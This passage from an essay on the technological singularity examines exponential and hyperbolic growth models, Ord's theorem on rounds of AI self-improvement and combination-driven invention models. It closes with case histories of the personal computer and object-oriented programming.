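The technology writer Kevin Kelly went further in his Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a response to Kurzweil's book. He argued that no date on an exponential curve could be the Singularity, because the curve looks the same from every position on it, so people at any time in history could have drawn a chart that seemed to shoot upwards just ahead of them.

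The algebra is short. Let the rate of innovation be *r*(*t*) = *r*₀ · 2^(*t*/*D*), where *r*₀ is the rate at the start and *D* is the time it takes to double. Compare the rate at some date *t* with the rate *s* years later:

*r*(*t* + *s*)/*r*(*t*) = 2^(*s*/*D*)

The date *t* cancels out. If the rate doubles every ten years, it increases 32-fold over the next 50 years, whether someone is looking ahead from 1800 or from 2000. The past looks equally flat from both dates, because the rate 50 years earlier was one thirty-second of the rate at that date.

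The same reasoning applies to the "knee of the curve", which Kurzweil described as the stage where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and which he thought technology was beginning to reach. On an ordinary chart, the knee depends on where the chart stops. If the chart ends at date *T* and is just tall enough to hold the curve, the curve reaches a tenth of that height at *T* − *D* log₂10, where *D* is the doubling time. That is always about 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge, or 33 years if the doubling time is ten years. Kelly included drawings by Philip Winston that extend such a curve ten years at a time, and with each extension the stretch that had looked vertical moves closer to the bottom of the chart.

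Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, accepted the main point, that an exponential looks the same everywhere and the Singularity is "not a discrete event". He rejected one of Kelly's illustrations, which extended Kurzweil's chart of milestones in evolution and technology up to the present. That chart measures years before the present on a logarithmic scale, where zero is infinitely far away, so no line can reach today. Kurzweil was right about this, but the algebra above doesn't depend on that chart.

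His better reply was that absolute levels matter. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million. Both increases were eightfold, so the curve had the same shape, but the second changed far more people's lives.

### A human time scale picks out a date

Kurzweil's reply also works for the tempo definition if one measures the gap between innovations against a fixed human timescale, such as a day. Suppose innovations as large as the computer initially come once every 20 years, and their rate doubles every decade, as Kurzweil estimates for what he calls paradigm shifts. After *t* years, the rate is *r*(*t*) = 2^(*t*/10)/20 per year. It reaches one a day when 2^(*t*/10) = 20 × 365 = 7,300, so *t* = 10 log₂7,300, or about 128 years.

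| Gap between large innovations | Years from the start |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 0 |
| 1 year | 43 |
| 1 month | 79 |
| 1 week | 100 |
| 1 day | 128 |
| 1 hour | 174 |

Nothing here is infinite, and the curve has no special point of its own. The date comes from comparing the curve with a human day. Kelly was therefore right about the mathematics but too quick to call the Singularity "meaningless", at least if the word refers to how change looks to people with ordinary human lives. (Hyperbolic growth is different, because its formula contains a special date whether or not anybody is watching.)

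The date of the Singularity doesn't depend much on which rate of innovation seems instantaneous. Someone overwhelmed by one innovation a week would date it 28 years earlier than someone overwhelmed by one a day. The doubling time matters much more, since a rate that doubled every 20 years would take about 257 years to reach one innovation a day.

These numbers fit poorly with Kurzweil's timetable. If the example starts in 2000, the gap in 2050 is still seven and a half months, too long for progress to look vertical to anyone. He could answer that computing power was doubling every year rather than every decade, and that he expected the rate of paradigm shift to keep accelerating once machines could redesign themselves, but both answers assume more than a steady doubling every decade.

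The fixed time scale also does not make the period brief. At this pace, going from one large innovation a year to one a day takes 85 years, about a human lifetime. Innovations keep coming faster after that, so once the period of seemingly instantaneous innovation begins, it does not end. It would be brief only if growth later stopped or people changed enough to keep up.

### Whether the human time scale stays fixed

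Kurzweil wrote that change would appear to tear the fabric of history from the viewpoint of "unenhanced biological humanity", although growth rates would stay finite. He also imagined scientists whose largely artificial brains ran 1,000 times faster than a present-day brain, so that one calendar year would be like a millennium to them.

If an observer thinks *c* times as fast as people do now, the experienced gap between innovations is *c*/*r*(*t*) rather than 1/*r*(*t*). At 7,300 times today's thinking speed, a person would experience 20 years between innovations that arrived daily, the same wait as at the start of the example. If thinking speed doubled every decade along with the rate of innovation, the experienced gap would never shrink, and the date 128 years ahead would never come for that person. If thinking speed doubled only every 20 years, the date would move to about 257 years ahead.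 These figures roughly quantify Moravec's plan to ride the curve.

A person who thought faster wouldn't necessarily understand more. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of living as a dog. A sped-up person might likewise have plenty of time to examine each innovation and still be unable to understand it. Laboratory experiments and building work wouldn't speed up along with the person's thinking, so they would seem painfully slow to that person.

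Help from AI also changes the time scale. An assistant that explains, sets up and runs a new tool can cut the time a person needs to adopt it from months to minutes, but the person's day still lasts 24 hours. Large innovations might arrive every morning and feel like ordinary news. Kurzweil's chapter includes an imaginary conversation in which Molly, a woman from 2004, worries about keeping up, and George, a machine from 2048, tells her that she will need just one virtual assistant. She suspects that it would keep her happy and in the dark. Her suspicion is reasonable, because a person can feel calm whether they are coping with rapid change themselves or an assistant is handling most of it out of sight.

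People are unlikely to all get the same enhancements or help at the same time. Vinge told Orban that part of society might absorb immense changes and move away from the rest, which unsettled him. In the 1998 debate, Finney described a "social shear" in which some people push ahead while others hang back, because new ideas leave the laboratory far faster than society can take them in. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than people could implement. Even if he was right, the tempo definition would give no single answer if people differed greatly in their ability to keep up, because innovation could seem instantaneous to one group and slow to another on the same day.

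### Reports from inside

People have claimed for decades that the Singularity is already under way. Vinge recalled that in 1982 an audience member at an AI conference thought one version of it, in which people and their technology form a larger organism, had happened centuries ago. In 1998 Damien Sullivan suggested that companies were already superhuman intelligences, since they make things, such as the Boeing 747, that no single person fully understands. He thought language, money, writing and law had either already produced the Singularity or were still producing it. His view fits a loose version of the definition based on superhuman intelligence, but it makes the event thousands of years long.

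In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence (Altman, 2025). He found this "much less weird than it seems like it should be". People were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph, he observed, but soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel. He wrote, "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes." He expected the coming years to feel impressive but manageable to those living through them.

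Fortune (2025) reported a heated debate on social media over Altman's claim that humanity had passed the "event horizon", and suggested that new research might support him. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to persuade people that everything would be fine when the default outcome was clearly not fine. Altman also runs a company with an obvious interest in keeping the public calm, so his description of how the change feels calls for some caution.

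It is still quite plausible as a description of how people adapt. Kelly had predicted something similar, arguing that nobody can perceive such a transition from within. He illustrated this with a story about cavemen around a campfire, one of whom announces excitedly that they are talking, while the others have no idea what he means. But Kelly accepted that people would notice things speeding up. He thought they would miss a change in the rules of the game. His story therefore supports the idea of an unnoticed Singularity in Vinge's sense much better than that of an unnoticed burst of innovations.

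A feeling of normality is also poor evidence about the rate of innovation. People would report it whether large innovations were arriving at the usual speed or were arriving very quickly and they had adapted. Altman's remark that the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" doesn't distinguish these cases, because by Kelly's algebra it is true at every date on an exponential. The remark also fits awkwardly with his claim that humanity had recently passed an event horizon, which needs some fixed standard outside the curve. Superintelligence could be that standard, but it is Vinge's standard and doesn't measure the speed of innovation.

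Altman expected progress to speed up, and thought AI might fit a decade of research into a year or a month. Even his most extravagant guess about 2035 put a year between breakthroughs, with people perhaps solving high-energy physics one year and beginning to colonize space the next.

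## When shrinking gaps between innovations reach zero

Innovation accelerates when the time between one innovation and the next keeps getting shorter. Whether it becomes instantaneous depends on how quickly these gaps shrink and whether anything stops them.

### Three sequences of gaps

Suppose the first large innovation takes 20 years to arrive, and each later gap is half as long as the last. Every gap uses up half the time left before year 40, so all of them fit into 40 years, however many there are. The tenth gap lasts about two weeks, and the infinitely many innovations that follow must all arrive in the next two weeks.

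Suppose instead that the *n*th gap lasts 20/*n* years. These gaps also start at 20 and 10 years and approach zero, but their total grows without limit. The third and fourth gaps together last more than 10 years, and so do the fifth to eighth, and the ninth to sixteenth. Each doubling of the number of innovations therefore takes more than a decade. Gaps shorter than a day come only after about 190 years and 7,300 innovations, and gaps shorter than a second only after about 417 years.

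The gaps might also halve until they reach one year and then stop shrinking, perhaps because nobody can design, build and test anything large in less time. In that case, five innovations would arrive in the first 39 years, followed by one every year.

| Innovation | Year of arrival if gaps halve | Year of arrival if the *n*th gap is 20/*n* years | Year of arrival if gaps halve down to one year |
|---|---|---|---|
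| 1st | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2nd | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5th | 38.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| 10th | Two weeks before year 40 | 58.6 | 43.8 |
| 20th | 20 minutes before year 40 | 72.0 | 53.8 |
| 100th | Under a nanosecond before year 40 | 103.7 | 133.8 |

For the tempo definition, the length of the minimum gap between innovations matters more than whether there is a minimum. If the minimum is one day, the gaps halve as before until about two days before year 40. After that, one large innovation arrives every day, which most people would find hard to distinguish from instantaneous innovation.

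People have fitted sequences like these to history. Sandberg records one example, the astronomer Gerald Hawkins's formula for the dates of "mindsteps", or fundamental shifts in human thinking. Each gap between mindsteps is a quarter of the last, which puts them at about 1543, 1926 and 2021, and all later ones before about 2053. Hawkins based the formula on only five data points, and many other sequences of shrinking gaps could fit those points, including some whose gaps don't add up to a finite total.

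### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Most models of accelerating technology ignore separate steps and treat progress as a smooth flow. The standard equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

where *A* is the level of technology, *k* sets the pace, and *r* (here an exponent, not the rate of innovation) measures how strongly existing technology helps people to make more. If *r* is 1, twice as much technology makes progress twice as fast. If *r* is 2, it makes progress four times as fast. The table starts from *A* = 1 and uses *k* = 0.05 per year, so growth begins at 5 percent a year in every row.

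| Exponent *r* | Kind of growth | *A* after 19 years | *A* after 100 years | When *A* becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1.95 | 6 | Never |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 2.2 | 12 | Never |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.6 | 148 | Never |
| 1.1 | Hyperbolic | 2.7 | 1,024 | Year 200 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 20 | No value | Year 20 |

When *r* is below 1, each doubling of *A* takes longer than the last. When *r* equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, about 14 years here, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. That fraction is one half for *r* = 2 and about 93 percent for *r* = 1.1. In both cases the doubling times add up to a finite total, as the halving gaps do.

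*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) showed, to Moravec's surprise, that any exponent above 1 gives a finite-time singularity. As the exponent approaches 1, the date moves further into the future but remains finite. Over the first 19 years, the curve for *r* = 1.1 is only about 5 percent above the exponential, a difference that noisy historical data could easily hide.

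The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) pointed out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that many people who expect a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth. The gaps of 20/*n* years produce such growth. After *n* innovations the rate is about *n*/20 a year, so the number of innovations grows exponentially at 5 percent a year.

Kurzweil preferred a formula that lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that a network of *n* users is worth about log *n* to each of them, and therefore about *n* log *n* in total. If knowledge, *A*, follows the same rule, it grows at a rate proportional to *A* + *A* log *A*. When *A* starts at 1, the solution is the double exponential *A* = exp(e^(*kt*) − 1), which eventually outgrows every ordinary exponential but is finite at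 every date.

With *k* = 0.05, the double exponential brings *A* to about 10^64 after a century, compared with 1,024 for the hyperbola with *r* = 1.1. The double exponential stays ahead until a minuscule fraction of a second before year 200, when the hyperbola overtakes it and goes to infinity. A formula with a finite-time singularity can therefore give much slower growth than one without, for almost its whole course.

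Kurzweil gave two other reasons for his choice. He thought that past trends matched a double exponential, and he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. The second reason is sound, but it only shows that a hyperbola must fail near its end and gives little evidence about which curve fits before then. The formula is also sensitive to small changes, since Moravec found that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back.

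### Machines that speed up research

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) built an early model of this kind from the price of computing, which then halved about every four years. He assumed that the price fell at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once machines had doubled the size of that community, the price would halve every two years, making it cheaper to add more machines.

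Let *c* be the size of the community, counting people and machines together, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Solomonoff's equations are

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *ac*

where *R* is the rate of spending on machines and *a* = (ln 2)/4 gives the four-year halving at the start. Together they imply d*c*/d*t* = *a*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*. The square of *c* makes this hyperbolic. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community (*R* = 1), *c* becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Spending a hundred times less postpones the date less than fivefold.

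Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he thought the weak point was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling, since past declines had required a series of radically new technologies. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. With a tenth of the spending, the community in his equations reaches that size only about six weeks before the infinity, so his forecast depends on the equations holding until then.

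To show what such a community might do, he listed relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, fission power, fusion bombs, lasers and large computers, and asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. This is very close to the tempo definition. The rate is finite, at about one large innovation every six weeks, but each might take a person years to understand.

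Moravec's first model, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), assumes that each addition to world knowledge *W* multiplies computer speed *V*, so that *V* = e^*W*. Speed grows exponentially if people add knowledge at a steady pace, but if computers do the work, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed, and *V* = −1/*t*, with time counted from the singularity at *t* = 0. Speed then doubles between 40 and 20 years before the singularity, again in the next 10 years, and again in the next five. If an innovation is anything that doubles computer speed, each gap between innovations is half as long as the one before.

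Moravec called his assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. His model still produced a singularity when he weakened the assumption to *V* = *W*², but *V* = *W* gave only exponential growth. His conclusion therefore depends on how strongly one advance builds on another, which is hard to measure.

In the basic model of *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, by the economist Ihor Kendiukhov (2020), people improve AI exponentially until it matches their own intelligence. AI then takes over the engineering, and growth becomes hyperbolic with an exponent of *r* = 2. If AI doubles every 18 months and people start out 100 times as intelligent, the singularity comes after about 12 years. A tenfold error in that starting ratio shifts the date by only about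 five years, but the date moves out to infinity as the exponent falls towards 1.

### Ord's theorem about rounds of improvement

All of these equations assume that better technology begins to speed up research the instant it exists. In practice, someone has to design a new system, build it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), therefore modelled self-improving AI as a series of rounds. Round *n* takes a generation time *T*ₙ and raises capability *A* by an amount Δ*A*ₙ. Ord's theorem is that *A* becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

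- The generation times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … have a finite sum.
- The improvements Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … have an infinite sum.

If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* is still finite on that date. If the improvements have a finite sum, *A* can never rise above its starting level plus that sum, even after infinitely many rounds. If the generation times have a finite sum but the improvements do not, infinitely many rounds finish by the date that the generation times add up to, and *A* passes every finite level before then.

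When each round produces exactly one large innovation, the gap between innovations equals the generation time. If the gaps start at 20 years and halve each time, they add up to 40 years, so the number of innovations becomes infinite in year 40. If the gaps shrink as 20/*n* years, or never fall below a fixed minimum, their sum grows without limit and the number of innovations never becomes infinite.

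A process can also fail because its improvements are too small. Walsh imagines an AI system in which each generation improves by half as much as the last. Its intelligence would never more than double, even if all those generations fit into 40 years.

Neither condition can make up for the other. In one of Ord's examples, round *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. This process has no singularity, even though a system starting at *A* = 1 reaches a number with 620 digits after four rounds, or about two years. In another, round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. This process reaches a singularity after about 101 years, but one year before then, *A* has risen by only about 460.

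Ord concludes from this that shortening each round matters more than enlarging each gain. A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date must become infinitely steep, and steepness is rise divided by run. The rise in any single round is finite, so no sequence of rises can produce a singularity if the rounds have a fixed length. If the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough, a rise of one unit per round can produce one. He therefore warns that a rising growth rate does not prove that a singularity is approaching. If growth were 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and the pattern continued, *A* would grow roughly as e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months, and would be finite at every date.

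This conclusion about infinity doesn't carry over to the tempo definition. Suppose every round takes one year, but each produces twice as many large innovations as the last, starting with one, because more machines work side by side. The tenth round produces 512, more than one a day. Innovation could therefore seem instantaneous because each round produces more, even if the rounds never get shorter.

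### Why generation times probably have a floor

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. AI systems can improve through several feedback loops, some much slower than others. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better training process takes months. Rewriting the software that surrounds a finished model can take seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. A model that kept redesigning it would probably soon run out of useful changes unless someone also improved the model.

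AI might greatly shorten each of these loops, but manufacturing, training or experiments would probably still take some minimum time. This is an unproven engineering judgment, and it doesn't specify how long that minimum is. A minimum of either one year or one minute would rule out an infinite rate of innovation, but people would experience the two very differently.

Once rounds of innovation reach a minimum length, progress is linear if each round adds a fixed amount and exponential if each adds a fixed percentage. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible and sketches how an intelligence explosion might then unfold. Progress starts at the exponential pace that human researchers can sustain. The growth rate rises as AI shortens the rounds, levels off at a much faster exponential pace once they can't get any shorter, and finally falls as capability approaches some upper limit. In this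 account, growth speeds up only temporarily, as the tempo definition requires, but the fastest progress comes after that period.

A fixed delay has a similar effect in a smooth model. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, studied equations in which better AI helps with research only after a deployment time *D*. Over any period of length *D*, the help comes from AI that existed before the period began. That AI has finite capability, so growth over the period is finite, and the same argument applies to the next period. With their illustrative values, capability becomes infinite after about 17 months if there is no delay. A three-month delay removes the singularity, but the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, a 100-fold gain becomes a 10,000-fold gain and then a 100-million-fold gain in just over a year. They caution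 that the proof doesn't cover systems in which some improvements help immediately.

Li and colleagues also let improvements arrive at random times in the version without a delay. If each one raises capability by 1 percent, the singularity falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months in 90 percent of cases. If each one doubles capability, the range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months. The tempo definition is about large innovations, so the wider range is the relevant one, and even someone who knew the right equation could predict only roughly when the burst would happen.

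### Innovations made from earlier innovations

So far the reason for acceleration has been that machines get better at research. Innovation could also accelerate because inventors make new things by combining old ones, so more inventions give them more combinations to try. *N* inventions form about *N*²/2 pairs. If inventors turn a constant share of those pairs into new inventions each year, d*N*/d*t* is proportional to *N*², and *N* becomes infinite at a finite date.

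In *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014) asked whether the gaps between innovations still shrink to zero when old inventions fall out of use. In their model, a new invention combines *k* earlier ones. They measured an invention's age by how many newer inventions had followed it, and tried two forms of ageing.

When ageing is slow, an invention's usefulness falls as a power of its age, *age*^(−*γ*). If *γ* is 0.5, an invention of age 100 is a tenth as useful as one of age 1. Very old inventions still contribute a little, so the usable stock keeps growing, in proportion to *N*^(1−*γ*). New inventions arrive at a rate proportional to *N*^(*k*(1−*γ*)), and a singularity occurs if *k* > 1/(1 − *γ*). When inventors combine pairs (*k* = 2), a singularity requires *γ* below 0.5, and growth is exponential if *γ* equals 0.5.

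When ageing is exponential, usefulness falls by a fixed percentage with each newer invention, and the usable stock can't grow beyond a fixed size. In Solé and colleagues' numerical example, it levels off at about half a million inventions. A stock of constant size yields new inventions at a constant rate, so the total number of inventions grows linearly and the gaps between them stop shrinking. Early growth still looks hyperbolic, so a hyperbola fitted to those years would predict a singularity that doesn't happen.

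Something like this may have happened with Solé and colleagues' own data. They fitted a hyperbola to the number of US patents from 1980 to 2010, and it became infinite in 2027. They acknowledged that choosing which years to fit was far from simple, and the two earlier periods they examined gave no singularity. The fitted curve implies that the total should have risen almost fivefold between the middle of 2011 and the middle of 2024, but US patent numbers rose by only half, from 8,000,000 in 2011 to 12,000,000 in 2024. Most patents also cover much smaller innovations than those in the tempo definition.

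In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) allowed inventors to combine any number of existing items. A new item can then replace another item in any combination that was already possible, so it at least doubles the number of possibilities. Each item therefore takes at most half as long to appear as the one before, which again gives the halving gaps. But their equation adds a finite number of new items in each fixed time step. Starting with two items and counting every combination gives totals of 2, 3, 7, 127 and then about 10^38. The totals become enormous but stay finite, and the halving argument no longer holds once a gap would be shorter than a step.

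Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) make the same point about this whole family of models in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*. The singularities appear when a smooth curve replaces the separate steps, and the original stepwise versions never become infinite. Ord's theorem implies the same for rounds of constant length.

Cortês and colleagues also let some old items disappear, and their results were very different from those of Solé's exponential ageing. In one example, growth exploded after 85 steps when no items were lost. Losing 0.4 percent of items per step delayed this to 167 steps, and losing 0.4999 percent delayed it to 686. At 1 percent, the items died out. The delay was long only when the loss rate was very close to the critical value of 0.5 percent.

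The difference comes from how the two models measure age. In Solé's model, faster invention also makes existing inventions obsolete faster. In the model by Cortês and colleagues, items disappear at a fixed rate per step, and a fast enough burst of invention exceeds the losses. Each model seems right for some technologies. A new phone soon replaces the previous one, but inventors still build things with wheels and transistors.

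### Where the formulas must fail

The best-known date of this kind, Friday 13 November 2026, has just passed. Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors calculated it in 1960 by fitting a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and finding when the curve became infinite. With the rounded constants that Bellina and colleagues give, the curve puts the population at about 3.3 billion in 1960, close to the actual 3 billion. For 2016 it gives 21.5 billion, when the actual population was about 7.5 billion. The curve stopped fitting decades before 2026 because population growth slowed from about 1970.

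A model with a finite-time singularity must therefore fail by the date of the singularity, and could fail much earlier. Something that the equation leaves out must take over by then, but the equation doesn't show what it will be. Sandberg compares this with theories of gravity, in which singularities mark the limits of a theory that works well elsewhere. The comparison is logically fair, but theories of gravity have passed many precise tests away from their singularities, while models of technological growth have passed far fewer.

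A formula can still be useful if it fails only near the end. With *r* = 2 and a singularity after 20 years, *A* has grown about a thousandfold by one week before the singularity. A model that was right until then would have described nearly all the change that anyone could experience. But it is hard to know in advance that the model will stay right for that long. Ord points out that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because both of his conditions depend on what happens in all the later rounds.

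Whether growth produces a singularity can also depend on how it is measured. Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if one measures intelligence on a logarithmic scale. A singularity would remain on that scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Other changes of measure can remove it. Ord gives an example in which a measure becomes infinite without anything impossible happening. If a machine becomes perfectly reliable, its average time between failures becomes infinite, while the share of tasks it completes correctly only reaches 100 percent.

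Only finitely many large innovations can be in use on any date, because each is a separate thing that a person or machine has to build and put to work. The gap between two innovations could be exactly zero if they arrived together, but an endless series of innovations could not fit into a finite time unless the work required for each one shrank toward zero.

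## The personal computer and object-oriented programming as examples

Counting large innovations requires a unit, and the tempo definition offers two, a product (the personal computer) and a method of writing programs (object-oriented programming). Both took decades to get from a first working version to wide use. Economists have at least rough estimates of how computers affected productivity, but software engineers have never agreed on how much object-oriented programming helped.

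A personal computer is one that is cheap and simple enough for one person to have to themselves. In the 1960s most computers were mainframes, large machines that an institution owned and many people shared. Alan Kay recalls in *The Early History Of Smalltalk* that in 1967 he first imagined putting a room-sized machine on a desk. There would be millions of machines, mostly outside institutions' control, instead of a few thousand mainframes. The implications almost frightened him.

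Suppose a bank wants a program to manage its customers' accounts. In the procedural style, which is older than object-oriented programming, the programmer might keep every balance in one large table and write separate procedures that read and change it. Any procedure can alter any balance directly, so changing the table's layout may break code throughout the program.

In the object-oriented style, the programmer defines a class called Account, which combines a balance with two operations, deposit and withdraw. Each customer's account is an object of that class, with its own balance. Under this arrangement, called encapsulation, the rest of the program can change a balance only through those two operations, so the programmer needs to write the overdraft check only once, inside withdraw.

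If the bank later offers savings accounts, the programmer can define SavingsAccount as a kind of Account. The new class inherits the balance and both operations, and the programmer adds only the code that pays interest. The same operation can work differently for different objects, which programmers call polymorphism. A "month end" operation might pay interest on a savings account and charge a fee on an ordinary one.

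In *Does OO sync with the way we think?*, Hatton (1998) found the literature rather vague about what makes a system object-oriented, but listed encapsulation, inheritance and polymorphism as features that all such systems seem to share. A programmer can use some of these features without the others, so it is hard to say when object-oriented programming arrived.

### From the Alto to half of American homes

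Kay calls the LINC, which Wesley Clark designed around 1962, the first personal computer. The Xerox Alto came much closer to what people now mean by the term. Xerox developed it at PARC, its research centre in Palo Alto, California. Work began in 1972, according to Byte's *Computer History* (1981), and the Centre for Computing History's *Xerox Alto personal computer is developed at Xerox PARC* dates the Alto's introduction to 1 March 1973.

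The Alto was the first computer with a graphical user interface, which lets people work with pictures on the screen as well as typed commands. The machine worked, but Xerox never sold it, and very few people could use it. The company built about 2,000 for its own offices, universities and research laboratories, according to *Y Combinator's Xerox Alto* (2016). The first one cost $12,000 to make, and the Computer History Museum's *Alto I CPU with monitor, mouse, keyboard and 5-key chording keyset* suggests that a commercial version might have sold for $40,000.

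The public market began with a much cruder machine, the Altair 8800, a kit for hobbyists that went on sale in 1975. Apple followed in 1977 with the Apple II, which buyers didn't have to assemble, and IBM brought out its PC in 1981. Other manufacturers copied IBM's design, which became the standard for offices.

The US Census Bureau began asking about home computers in 1984, when 8.2 percent of households had one. *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States* (Newburger, 2001) reports that the share rose to 15.0 percent in 1989, 22.8 percent in 1993, 36.6 percent in 1997, 42.1 percent in December 1998 and 51.0 percent in August 2000. If ownership rose steadily between the last two surveys, it passed half of households around the middle of 2000, about 27 years after the Alto and 25 years after the Altair.

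The spread was gradual even at its fastest, between the last two surveys, when the share of households with a computer rose by about 5.3 percentage points a year.

Half of households is an arbitrary threshold, and some groups reached it much earlier than others. In 2000, 88 percent of families with incomes of $75,000 or more had a computer, compared with 28 percent of those with incomes below $25,000. Many people also used computers outside the home. Four in five school-age children used one at school, while only two in three had access to one at home. A wealthy family or an office worker would therefore date the arrival of the personal computer to years before 2000, though still long after 1973.

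### From Simula to general use

The origins of object-oriented programming are even harder to trace. Kay first saw something like it around 1961, when he was a programmer in the US Air Force. An unknown colleague had designed a tape format in which each file contained its data, the procedures for reading and updating that data, and a list of pointers to those procedures. Anyone could use the file without knowing how its data were laid out.

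In 1966 Kay started graduate school at the University of Utah, where he found on his desk a program that didn't work and documentation he couldn't understand. He and another student unrolled the program listing 80 feet down a hall and crawled over it until they worked out what it did. The program was Simula, a Norwegian language for simulations that let a programmer write one description and create many independent objects from it.

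Brooks (1995), in *"No Silver Bullet" Refired*, credits Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra with first sketching the idea of objects. He calls the 1967 version of Simula, by Ole-Johan Dahl and Kristen Nygaard, the idea's first and most influential development. In the early 1970s, Kay's group at PARC took the idea further with Smalltalk, a language in which everything is an object and objects interact only by exchanging messages. Kay named this approach "object-oriented". In his history, he dates the first real Smalltalk to 1972 and the release version to 1980–83.

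Historians and engineers disagree about which object-oriented language came first. Hsu names Smalltalk in *Connections between the Software Crisis and Object-Oriented Programming*, while the software engineer Linda Northrop named Simula at a 2007 panel. Both choices are reasonable, since Simula had classes and inheritance, but Smalltalk was the first to make objects the basis of a whole system.

Most programmers encountered the method later, through C++. Bjarne Stroustrup of Bell Labs began adding classes to the popular language C in 1979, and a commercial version followed in 1985. As Hsu explains, C++ violated what some enthusiasts considered core principles of the method, but its similarity to older languages may have helped it spread. By 1995 it was the closest thing the industry had to a standard object-oriented language. Sun Microsystems released Java that year, which requires programmers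 to put practically all their code inside classes.

The year 1995 is therefore a reasonable estimate of when object-oriented programming came into wide use, though no census recorded how programmers worked. The lags below use this date.

| Starting point | Year | Finishing line | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 1962 | Half of US households, 2000 | 38 |
| Xerox Alto | 1973 | Half of US households, 2000 | 27 |
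| Altair 8800 | 1975 | Half of US households, 2000 | 25 |
| Apple II | 1977 | Half of US households, 2000 | 23 |
| IBM PC | 1981 | Half of US households, 2000 | 19 |
| Simula 67 | 1967 | Wide use of C++, about 1995 | 28 |
| Smalltalk-72 | 1972 | Wide use of C++, about 1995 | 23 |
| Commercial C++ | 1985 | Wide use of C++, about 1995 | 10 |

The length of the lag depends heavily on the starting point, but neither innovation looks instantaneous whichever one is chosen. Most of these lags are longer than the 14-year average from Fink and colleagues, which measures adoption by countries rather than households.

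The end point set for object-oriented programming may also be too early. People can write in C++ or Java and still organise their programs in the old procedural way. InfoQ's *No Silver Bullet Summary* (2008) reports that at the 2007 panel, the software writer Martin Fowler joked that people outside the conference "use the languages - but they have no idea about the ideas." If he was even partly right, the object-oriented method spread more slowly than the languages did.

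Brooks had a convincing explanation for the slow spread. A firm that switches to object-oriented programming does most of the extra work at the start, when its programmers have to learn a new way of thinking and make classes general enough to reuse. Most of the benefit comes later, when they extend the program or build its successors. He quoted the columnist James Coggins, who thought that the method would not speed up a team's first or second project, but that the fifth in the same family would go "blazingly fast".

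This gives a rough minimum for the lag. In the 1990s, a new version of a commercial program took about 18 to 24 months, so a team that built one version after another would wait six to eight years before starting on the fifth. A faster computer could not have shortened this wait much, because the programmers spent it learning from their own earlier work.

### The part Kay's group played in both

The two examples share some of their history. Kay's Learning Research Group at Xerox PARC created Smalltalk, which ran on the Alto. The group's report, *Personal Dynamic Media* (1976), covers Smalltalk and the "interim Dynabook", a stand-in for the handheld computer Kay wanted to build. A heading in *The Early History of Smalltalk* calls them "two bets".

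Kay saw the personal computer and object-oriented programming as parts of one project, which he called personal computing. He reasoned that no applications programmer could anticipate what millions of individual users would need, so the users would have to adapt much of the software themselves. That required a language that beginners could use, and Smalltalk was meant for beginners, including children.

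Kay's group can't take sole credit for either example. Chuck Thacker led the design of the Alto, and the LINC and Simula were both older than the group's work. Most people's first computers were influenced more by hobbyist machines like the Altair, at least until graphical interfaces became common. Kay wrote that dividing the credit accurately was "intractably difficult" because so many people were involved.

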